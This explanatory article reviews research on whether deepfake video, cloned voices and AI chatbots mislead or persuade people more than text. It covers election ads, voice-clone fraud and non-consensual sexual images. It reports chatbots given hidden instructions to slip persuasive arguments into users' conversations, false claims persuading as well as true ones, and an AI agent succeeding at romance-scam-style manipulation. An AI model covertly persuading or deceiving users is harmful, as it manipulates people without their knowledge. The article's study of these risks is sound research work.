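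A fake can also keep its influence because people never look for a correction. *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* reports an experiment on cancer prevention in which deepfakes created more false beliefs than text did, and made people who considered the issue important to them less likely to check the facts.

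## Is conversation more powerful than video?

A written conversation with an AI system changes people's minds more than a short campaign video does, at least on policy questions and when researchers pay people to take part. The main reason is probably that a conversation contains more facts and arguments. Few people have such conversations in ordinary life, which may cancel much of the advantage.

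Conversation can also respond to a person's reasons, which a video can't do. Suppose a nurse sees the fake video of Anna Holt promising the hospital to donors. The nurse believes it but still supports Holt, because the other candidate wants to close the local school. A chatbot can ask the nurse what matters most in this election, learn about the school, and argue that Holt would close it too.

### Conversations and fixed messages

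In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults either discuss a political issue with a chatbot that tried to change their minds or read a 200-word AI-written message. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 percentage points more than its messages did, making them 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

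The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, though, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Some of the conversations' advantage may come from their length, just as a long text did better than a short vignette in the foreign policy experiment.

Giving the models people's initial opinions or personal details increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. A chatbot without this information can still respond to whatever people type, so the small increase doesn't rule out that responding helps persuade them.

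In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI worked better than reading a single generic message, although most of their persuasive AI treatments shifted attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants across three experiments, so they could detect smaller differences than most researchers can.

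### The number of facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also led by Hackenburg, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than every group. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted opinion by 6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale.

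The researchers then tried to close the gap. They coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested an AI limited to human message lengths and writing speeds.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
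| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, which made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of the unrestricted AI's 37. Both versions of the AI had about as many turns per conversation, and so about as many chances to respond. The restrictions cut the AI's effect on opinion by roughly 30%, from about 14 points to about 10. That is still more than the fixed messages achieved in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which suggests that responding helps too, though the comparison is loose because the models and issues differed.

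Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. So a written conversation can deceive people without fake video or audio.

However, telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested an instruction, taken from Hackenburg's earlier study, that told models to rely on information. The instruction lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to three other models.

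*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Using facts was the least effective way to get people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, although attitudes changed mostly among those who didn't yet support it.

In the contest with the professional fundraisers, AI conversations increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. Without a comparable test of deepfakes, we can't tell whether a fake video would have increased donations more.

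These effects fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on new donations.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. They report larger effects than researchers typically find for video advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that the conversations in the American experiment shifted support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later.

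But the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues caution that those experiments had different participants and settings, so the gap may not be due to the chatbot. The shift was also much smaller than the roughly 10 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for policy issues, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

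In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how well AI chatbots and video could persuade Americans that immigrants who are in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI in writing, watch a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing the same side, or watch an unrelated video. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 points.

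They had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, but this result has the same weakness as the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

The immigration result is the best evidence that a written conversation can persuade more than a video, but it doesn't show that the chatbots did better because they responded to voters. The chatbots in that study wrote a median of 614 words, while a one-minute video holds about 150. Reading 614 words takes about three minutes at 200 words a minute, not counting typing. The video was therefore probably more effective per minute of the voter's attention. A campaign that can get only one minute from each voter might do better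 with the video.

Newer models may have widened the gap. An earlier study with Claude 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found no clear difference between chatbots and campaign advertisements.

None of these experiments included a deepfake. The videos argued openly for a position, and video adds little to an argument, as the section on persuasion explained. A deepfake of Holt promising the hospital would appear to show the event, while a chatbot could only claim that it happened. But the chatbot could answer a voter who says, "All politicians do that." A forger could also use both, posting the video and then having chatbots argue with anyone who doubts it.

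### When nobody sets up the conversation

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's hidden arguments about universal basic income had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation (0.034 SD versus 0.36 SD). The researchers chose the topic because it seemed easy to raise and few people have firm views on it, but the chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

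Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.068 SD among people who received at least one because of the instruction. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as strong. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

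People were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users might succeed in more conversations but lose more users.

A hidden instruction to a chatbot can have more effect when people discuss the topic at length. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Instructing it to present social media favourably, rather than give a balanced view, shifted opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The small effect over the eight weeks therefore suggests that people seldom discuss the persuader's topic for long enough, not that chatbots can't persuade covertly.

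Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get people's attention or change views they already hold. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the same research found traditional methods currently scale better. The lower cost per voter is of limited use if a campaign runs out of people willing to talk to a chatbot.

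Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that support Simon's argument. In one week of September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, only about 0.51% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting. People who raise politics are probably also more interested in it than most, and so harder to persuade. Video campaigns need attention too, but a viewer only has to watch for a minute and doesn't have to type anything.

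### Does a voice help?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which predates most of these studies, rated the model's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium risk. In a test with more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. A week later, the effects were close to zero. According to DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text*, the AI's written material was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons.

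OpenAI used different methods and human baselines for the two ratings, so they don't show that text was more persuasive than voice. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o is no longer in use.

A newer trial with the same model shows that spoken conversations can change opinions even without an instruction to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain either talk to the AI about feminism for about ten minutes or only record their own views. When the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, it shifted opinion by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale. When it took the opposite side, the shift was 0.38 points. The trial had no text version, so it can't show whether typing would have worked better.

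### Facts per minute

If the number of facts matters as much as Hackenburg's experiments suggest, an AI should be less persuasive in speech than in text, because people read faster than anyone normally talks. This is an inference from experiments with text, and no large trial has tested it.

The unrestricted AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, or about 52 words per checkable claim. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Suppose a spoken version talks for half of that time at 150 words a minute:

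claims = 14 minutes × 0.5 × 150 words per minute ÷ 52 words per claim ≈ 20

That is between the restricted AI's 12 claims and the unrestricted AI's 37. If each extra claim adds a little less than the one before, as the data suggest, a drop from 37 claims to 20 would reduce the AI's 14 points by about 2. The same limit would apply to a talking avatar, since adding a face doesn't make speech faster.

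Speech may also carry fewer facts per word. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between students and an AI and found that spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than written ones. If each claim takes a third more words in speech, the AI in the example would make only 15 claims and lose about 3 points. But they also found that repetition helped speakers stay coherent while they explored a wider range of ideas.

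A designer could avoid much of the problem by showing the words on screen. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) showed people the words when GPT-5 argued with them aloud. Both spoken and written arguments shifted beliefs more than conversations about an unrelated topic. But the spoken group had only 24 people and the main written group 32, far too few to tell which worked better.

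### Rapport and ease of use

A friendly voice might make up for the missing facts by building rapport, but the evidence for this is weak. When the AI in the trial by Frantzi and colleagues flattered people and avoided challenging them, they enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions didn't shift more. But the trial could easily have missed an effect, because the AI behaved this way in at least 87% of conversations in every group, leaving few others for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cites research in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

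Voice has done better in selling. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which 212 people got advice on buying a camera. A voice whose intonation matched what the customer already knew gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and more personal. Earlier comparisons of voice and text had mixed results, perhaps because some of the synthetic voices were poor. Liking the adviser may also matter more when people choose a camera than when they judge a tax policy.

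A voice can also make a message less persuasive. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI voices that tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. A writer can avoid this effect by not revealing a gender.

Adding a face to an AI conversation has shown no clear benefit so far. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had people talk for seven minutes with an AI version of their older selves, through text, voice or a photorealistic avatar. All three formats made people feel more connected to their future selves than a neutral conversation did, and the formats did not differ significantly from one another. The trial had only 92 people in four groups, so it could have missed even a fairly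 large advantage for the avatar. It also measured how people felt about their own future, which may have little to do with how they respond to a political argument.

Voice might still reach people who dislike typing or whose hands are busy. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 571 people in Germany to be interviewed by an AI in speech, in writing or in whichever form they preferred. The completion rate varied between the groups, so the form can affect whether people finish. But speech isn't always easier. In early tests, some people complained that the voice interrupted them while they were thinking.

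These were neutral interviews, not attempts to persuade, but holding people's attention matters for persuasion too. At the rate in the example above, a spoken AI would need about 26 minutes to make the 37 claims that the written one made in 14 minutes.

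## Whether video reaches more people, and the 2026 US midterm elections

A fake video may do more harm than a written lie simply because it reaches more people. Most experiments can't test this, because researchers make sure every participant gets the message. Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that video can attract a lot of attention, but there is much weaker evidence on whether that attention changes more minds than text would.

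### What equal exposure hides

The total effect of a message has two parts:

total effect = number of people who take it in × average effect on each of them

Laboratory experiments measure only how much a video or text affects each person who sees it. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, videos shifted agreement about twice as much as their transcripts did, so a text would have the same total effect if it reached about twice as many people. Audiences can easily differ by more than that. If a video reached ten times as many people as a text, its total effect would be about 20 times as large, mostly because of its reach.

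Video may well have a larger audience than text. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe how younger Americans have moved from platforms built around text and images to Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They cite a survey in which 37% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly got news from social media creators, people who build a following by posting their own content. Donald Trump's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan had more than 50 million plays on YouTube in the ten days before the 2024 election.

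But Rogan already had a huge following, and a forger's clip has to compete with everyone else's. The people who choose to watch it may already agree with it, so even a large audience could include few people left to persuade. People in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues were slightly more willing to share a video than its transcript, but saying so in a survey is easier than posting something under one's own name.

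### Creators against newsletters

During the 2024 US election campaign, Chmel and colleagues ran a field experiment that included a text-only group. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and followed them from August 2024 to January 2025.

Most participants got recommendations to follow five new creators. The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants to progressive creators who mostly covered politics, progressive creators who rarely did, or creators who avoided politics, and they also varied the incentive. Some people got only the recommendations, others also got a dollar for each creator they followed, and others could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. A control group got nothing, and the text group got short summaries of progressive messages similar to those in some of the videos.

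The main results compare people who took the quizzes with the other groups. Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's policy views left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with following non-political creators. It also raised donations to liberal rather than conservative causes by around 10 percentage points. People assigned the mostly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Each combination of creator and incentive had only about 360 people, so the size of the effect on reported votes is quite uncertain. Chmel and colleagues found no effect on turnout or protest.

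The videos generally had larger effects than the text messages, but the medium may not be the reason, because the two groups also differed in many other ways.

| | Creator videos with quizzes | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Around 11 to 15 videos from each of five creators | Five bullet points every two weeks |
| Pay for attention | Up to $180 | None |
| Messenger | Someone participants got to know over months | A summary sent by email and SMS |

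A typical quiz participant probably watched one to two hours of the assigned videos. Someone in the text group could have read everything in a few minutes, or deleted it unread. The text's weaker effect could therefore be due to lower reach, if many people deleted it, or to weaker persuasion, if they read it and were not convinced.

The quizzes also paid people to watch, whereas the reach objection is about whether video attracts viewers without payment. The group that got only recommendations is closer to ordinary life, and it watched only modestly more of the creators than people who got no recommendations. A result more favourable to video is that people kept watching the progressive creators after the payments stopped, so some had evidently come to like them.

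Trust in the creators may matter more than the medium. During the experiment, the mostly political creators posted about 148 political videos each, and the mostly apolitical ones about 23. Yet the two groups had similar effects on their followers, who rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. A forger with a new account has no such trust, but a deepfake of a popular creator might benefit from some of the trust in that creator. The experiment used only genuine videos, so it didn't test this.

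People assigned to watch the non-political videos became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes got people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular there. If so, a video on any topic can influence people by leading them to scroll through other content.

### Engagement without persuasion

Views and shares are not a reliable measure of a video's danger, because the videos that spread best don't always persuade best. Sui (2026), in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, found a case where spread and persuasion moved in opposite directions. Strategists in both American parties now urge candidates to film themselves the way influencers do, in casual settings and talking to viewers like friends. Sui analysed 16,572 Instagram Reels (short videos) from 200 accounts of candidates for state legislatures. Candidates widely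 used informal visuals, which predicted more engagement, but they seldom talked in the friendly, personal way.

One candidate for the South Carolina legislature told Sui that likes aren't votes. Engagement on Instagram also can't show why a video did well, because popular candidates may film more casually. Sui therefore ran two preregistered experiments with AI-generated videos, changing the visual style and the script's friendliness while keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither change made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

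The experiments measured viewers' impressions rather than votes. A video that slightly lowered viewers' respect for a candidate could still help that candidate if it reached enough people who had never heard of them. The experiments also compared one video with another, so they don't show whether a written post would have done better.

*Soundtracking Policy* (Clark, 2026) tested whether background music changes how people respond to two social media videos, one about homelessness and one about arrests by US immigration officers. Music made both videos seem more credible and more worth sharing, but it increased emotion and sympathy only for the homelessness video. It didn't detectably change support for any policy with either video.

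Music could still make a fake more harmful. If the footage slightly persuades people and music doubles the number who share it, the total effect could double even though the music itself persuades nobody. But the experiment measured how shareable people found the videos, and actual sharing may rise much less.

### AI advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns tried AI video on a large scale before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Deck credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies spending of about $60,000 in that cycle.

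The count rose quickly during 2026. The first two rows below come from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The third is an estimate by Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, reported in Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). The fourth comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and the last from Deck. The later totals may not use exactly the same method as the earlier ones.

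| Reported in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Early October | More than 200 | More than $100 million |
| 21 October | – | $137 million |
| 12 November | – | $187 million |

The September figures average nearly half a million dollars per ad. AI may have made the ads cheap to produce, but their sponsors still had to pay to show them to voters. A forger without that money has to rely on people sharing the fake for free.

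These sums were roughly 2 to 3% of total ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). Dale Leal cites an estimate of more than $10 billion from the tracking firm AdImpact. AI ads' true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan team can count only those that carry an AI disclaimer, that news media or AdImpact report, or that its own staff notice and confirm. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, though some states have their own rules, and 69% of the AI ads found by September had none.

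The $187 million also includes spending on ads that sponsors only "enhanced" with AI, so it doesn't measure spending on deepfakes or on lies.

### The synthetic James Talarico

Two widely reported ads showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Reuters (2026) describes one that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March. In it, a realistic AI-generated version of Talarico stands in front of a Texas flag and calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed the ad, but he had written those words on social media years earlier. A small label in the corner read "AI-generated".

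The campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, released another ad. It shows Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. Dale Leal notes that this ad also drew on things Talarico had really said, but put them in an obviously unreal scene. A notice about AI appears 20 seconds in.

These ads complicate the comparison between fake video and fake text, because the quotations were based on real posts. A viewer who realised that the first video was synthetic could still find the posts. The video added a face and a voice, and the impression that Talarico was still proudly saying such things in 2026. A plain text ad could have quoted the same posts with their dates.

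Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks this might have served Paxton better. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), she argues that voters on both the left and the right distrust AI, so a synthetic video can turn attention from the opponent's words to the sponsor's methods. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor tells Axios that such an ad can still affect voters emotionally when they recognise it as synthetic. The experiments on labelled deepfakes make O'Connor's point plausible, but neither she nor Kreps offers measurements of these ads.

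Even a synthetic ad that spreads widely online may reach few people who can vote in Texas, and fewer who are undecided. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos mainly spread among online influencers who already support the candidate. That could bring in donations and followers from across the country but do little to win a local race. Such ads can also take up the target's time. An expert quoted by PolitiFact expects candidates to spend more time answering false narratives instead of getting their own message out.

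### Why the result can't settle it

Who won doesn't show whether the ads worked, because the result also depends on how the targeted candidates would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose Anna Holt, the invented mayor, would have got 55% of the vote, but a fake video lowers her share by 3 points. She wins with 52%, and commentators conclude that the video failed. If she had started at 51%, the same drop would have made her lose.

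In Texas, the AI ads were also only a small part of what voters saw. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Senate race in less than three weeks of September, and 82.5% of it came from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Any effect of one synthetic video would be hard to separate from the effects of other synthetic videos and everything else that influenced voters that autumn.

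Comparing many races doesn't reliably show whether AI ads changed votes. Parties spend the most on attacking opponents they fear will win, so candidates who face deepfakes may do better than other candidates even if the deepfakes cost them votes. Republican groups also ran most of the AI ads, so the ads would seem more effective in a good year for Republicans, whatever their actual effect. Asking voters whether an ad swayed them is also unreliable, because people often can't tell what changed their minds, and some would rather not admit that an ad did.

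Random assignment could separate the effect of the ads from all this. A campaign could randomly divide a state's precincts into four groups and spend the same amount in each of the first three, running the synthetic video in one, an ordinary video ad in another, and a text version with the same quotations in the third. The fourth group would get none of these ads. Because the three groups would have equal budgets but not necessarily equal exposure, differences in vote counts would reflect both reach and persuasion. Surveys could then show how many people noticed each version and what they thought of the candidate.

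Such a trial would have to be large. If researchers surveyed randomly assigned individuals in a close race instead of comparing precincts, they would need roughly this many people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 4 ÷ (difference in vote share)²

Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect a shift of 2 percentage points. If only a quarter of the people assigned to an ad noticed it, the average shift would fall to half a point, and they would need 160,000 per group. Asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce both sample sizes considerably.

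News coverage could also carry a controversial deepfake into precincts that weren't supposed to get it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. And researchers couldn't ethically spread a damaging lie in a real election. But a campaign that already plans to run a labelled AI ad could withhold it from randomly chosen areas and let outside researchers publish the results.

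## Fraud, intimate images and disputed evidence

The midterm advertisements were meant to win votes, but people also use fake media to steal money, humiliate someone or escape blame. Loth and colleagues expect the most dangerous medium to depend on the type of harm. If they are right, experiments on political scandals are little help in understanding a fake call from a relative or a fake sexual image.

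### A voice as proof of identity

Suppose Mayor Anna Holt's campaign treasurer gets a text message, apparently from Holt, asking for an urgent transfer. Anyone could have typed it, so a careful treasurer wants to speak to Holt first. If a call then comes in Holt's voice, the treasurer may think that settles the matter, because the voice seems to prove who is asking, even though it adds no new reason to pay.

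Cloning a voice is cheap. The man who made the fake Biden call before the New Hampshire primary got $150 for it and used a service that costs as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 Americans, each from two short recordings. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether both clips came from the same person.

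In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about the voices of 100 public figures, using a newer cloning system. The table shows how often people answered "same person". Barrington and colleagues' figures are for the median listener, while Tang and Groh's are shares of all answers.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| One person, both clips real | 100% | 69% |
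| One person, one clip a clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two similar people, both clips real | 11% | 26% |

People rejected far more of the genuine pairs in the newer study, so its lower figures don't mean that clones have got worse. Tang and Groh took their real clips from different interviews and podcasts, and a person can sound quite different from one to the next. A forger needs a clone that passes about as often as the real voice would. People answered "same" 43 percentage points more often for a real clip of the right person than for a clip of someone else of similar age, gender and accent. For a clone, the difference was 33 points, or about three quarters as large.

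Listeners did somewhat better when they knew to listen for AI. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and these listeners recognised 61% of the clones. They judged longer clips more accurately. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, whereas the Biden call lasted 40, so people may detect clones in long calls more often than these averages suggest. But someone who answers the phone and hears what sounds like their boss usually has no reason to suspect AI.

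Listeners didn't correctly name the speaker in about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials. Fraud in a relative's voice differs from these trials because the victim has heard the real voice for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well.

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* offers some support for this. Researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of those people and 47 strangers rate the clones and the real recordings. People who knew the speaker found the clone no more trustworthy than the real recording, and sometimes less. Strangers tended to rate the clone higher, perhaps because cloning software smooths out accents. That smoothing could also help friends detect a clone, since *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026)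 describes experiments in which accent differences affected whether people thought two recordings came from one speaker. A clone might therefore be more likely to deceive a bank clerk who has never met the customer than the customer's daughter.

But people may listen less critically when they think a relative is in trouble. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a caller ID that showed the familiar person's number. The people who took the calls found them highly persuasive, and participants thought such calls would work best in a family emergency. The study had only 14 participants and no calls in an unfamiliar voice, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the voice and how much from the caller ID.

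Many phone scams don't need a familiar voice, because the caller claims to be from a bank or a tax office. In these scams, AI mainly saves the fraudster the cost of hiring callers. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them in generic AI voices. People classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, and most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so a score below the 50% expected from guessing may reflect those particular voices. Still, AI voices can evidently pass for human on the phone.

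Practice may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at telling those voices from real ones.

### A video call in Hong Kong

Early in 2024, a finance employee at a multinational engineering firm in Hong Kong got an email about a confidential transaction and suspected a scam. But on a video call, people who looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other staff told him the request was genuine, so he authorised payments of about $25 million. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, according to eLearning Industry's *Training For The Deepfake Era*.

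The same employee doubted the request in writing and believed it on video. This is about as close as a real fraud can come to comparing the two, but it is not an experiment. The call added several apparent witnesses as well as faces and voices, and a second contact might have reassured him in any form. One case also doesn't show how often such calls fail. A company that spots a fake finance chief and hangs up has less reason to publicise it, and the many employees who pay false invoices sent by email rarely make the news.

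Text can also win trust over time. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which an AI agent and human operators each held written conversations with people for a week, as romance scammers do. The AI got 46% of them to comply with a request, compared with 18% for the humans. A romance scammer invents a person the victim has never met, so there is no familiar voice to imitate. The scammer does have to keep up a long conversation and remember what the victim has said, and a language model can do both cheaply.

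Voice and video are therefore more useful than text for impersonation fraud when the victim would otherwise check who is asking. They matter less when the fraudster can invent a new identity and build trust slowly.

### What the loss figures include

Official figures can't yet show whether fraud using AI-generated video and audio costs victims more than fraud using AI-generated text. Americans reported to the FBI about $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. About $893 million of that, or roughly 4%, came from 22,364 complaints linked to AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

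Not all of those complaints involve fake recordings. The FBI's AI category covers phishing emails as well as cloned voices and synthetic video, according to Alston Privacy, and HSToday also lists fake profiles and documents. The FBI counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. That must miss many cases, because a victim who recognised a clone would usually not have paid. It could also include some cases that don't belong, such as losses on a worthless "AI trading" program.

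About 71% of the AI-linked losses, or $632 million, came from investment fraud. Only about $30 million came from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a payment. The Hong Kong case most closely resembles this type of fraud, and the payments in that case nearly equaled a year of AI-linked US losses from it. Americans reported losing $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and about 1% of that was AI-linked. This type of fraud usually relies on email, but cases in the category may also involve a phone or video call.

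People aged 60 and over account for 39% of AI-linked losses, only slightly more than their 37% share of all internet crime losses. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts their AI-linked losses at $352 million. These figures give little support to the common assumption that voice clones mainly threaten the old.

Figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, are broken down by how criminals made contact, but not by whether they used AI. The table gives some of the 2025 figures from Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

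| Contact method | Reports | Total losses | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 411,424 | $639 million | $1,000 |
| Email | 361,081 | $569 million | $415 |
| Phone call | 290,427 | $1,108 million | $1,835 |
| Social media | 197,776 | $2,053 million | $300 |

People lost nearly as much money to phone scams as to text and email scams combined, though they reported fewer than half as many phone scams. Phone scams also seem to succeed more often. According to the FTC, 11% of reports that involved a loss began with a phone call and 7% with a text message. Because people reported far more texts than calls overall, a reported call was about twice as likely to have cost someone money.

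This is consistent with a live voice making fraud more effective, but there are other explanations. People may be more likely to report a suspicious text, because they have a copy of it, than a call they hung up on and forgot. Criminals may also save their calls for victims who seem rich or have already replied to a message. The same row also includes both voice clones and human callers who used no AI.

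Social media, which combines text, images, audio and video, accounted for the largest losses in the table. Impostor scams of all kinds cost people $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but the FTC's total includes scams that began by text, phone, email and other routes. To learn what cloning adds, investigators would have to record whether victims believed they heard or saw someone they knew, and at what point in the fraud.

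### Sexual images made without consent

A fake sexual image can harm the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Ching and colleagues write that the damage comes from being shown in realistic sexual poses, and that the makers mean to embarrass and humiliate that person. They base this on earlier literature rather than on the experiments in their review.

The experiments in the review tested how deepfakes affect viewers' beliefs, memories and behaviour, so they could hardly have measured the harm to the person depicted. For example, someone might make a sexual deepfake of a teacher and post it, clearly labelled as AI, in a chat group of 200 parents and colleagues. If a researcher surveyed the group and found that nobody believed the event had happened or thought the teacher any worse at the job, a persuasion experiment would count that as no effect. The teacher would still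 have to face 200 people without knowing which of them had watched the video.

Realism, correction and reach therefore matter much less for fake intimate images than for political fakes. The person has to be recognisable, but the image doesn't have to survive close inspection, so better realism may add little once the likeness is good. A label or fact-check can correct a false belief, but viewers may not hold one. Someone can also cause fear and extort money by sending the image only to the victim and threatening to publish it.

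Text can do some of this too. A written sexual story about the teacher would be degrading, and a false rumour of an affair might harm the teacher more if people believed it. But readers of a story have to imagine the scene, whereas the deepfake shows the teacher's own face. Most people would probably find the video the worse violation, though none of the review's comparisons between deepfakes and text tested this.

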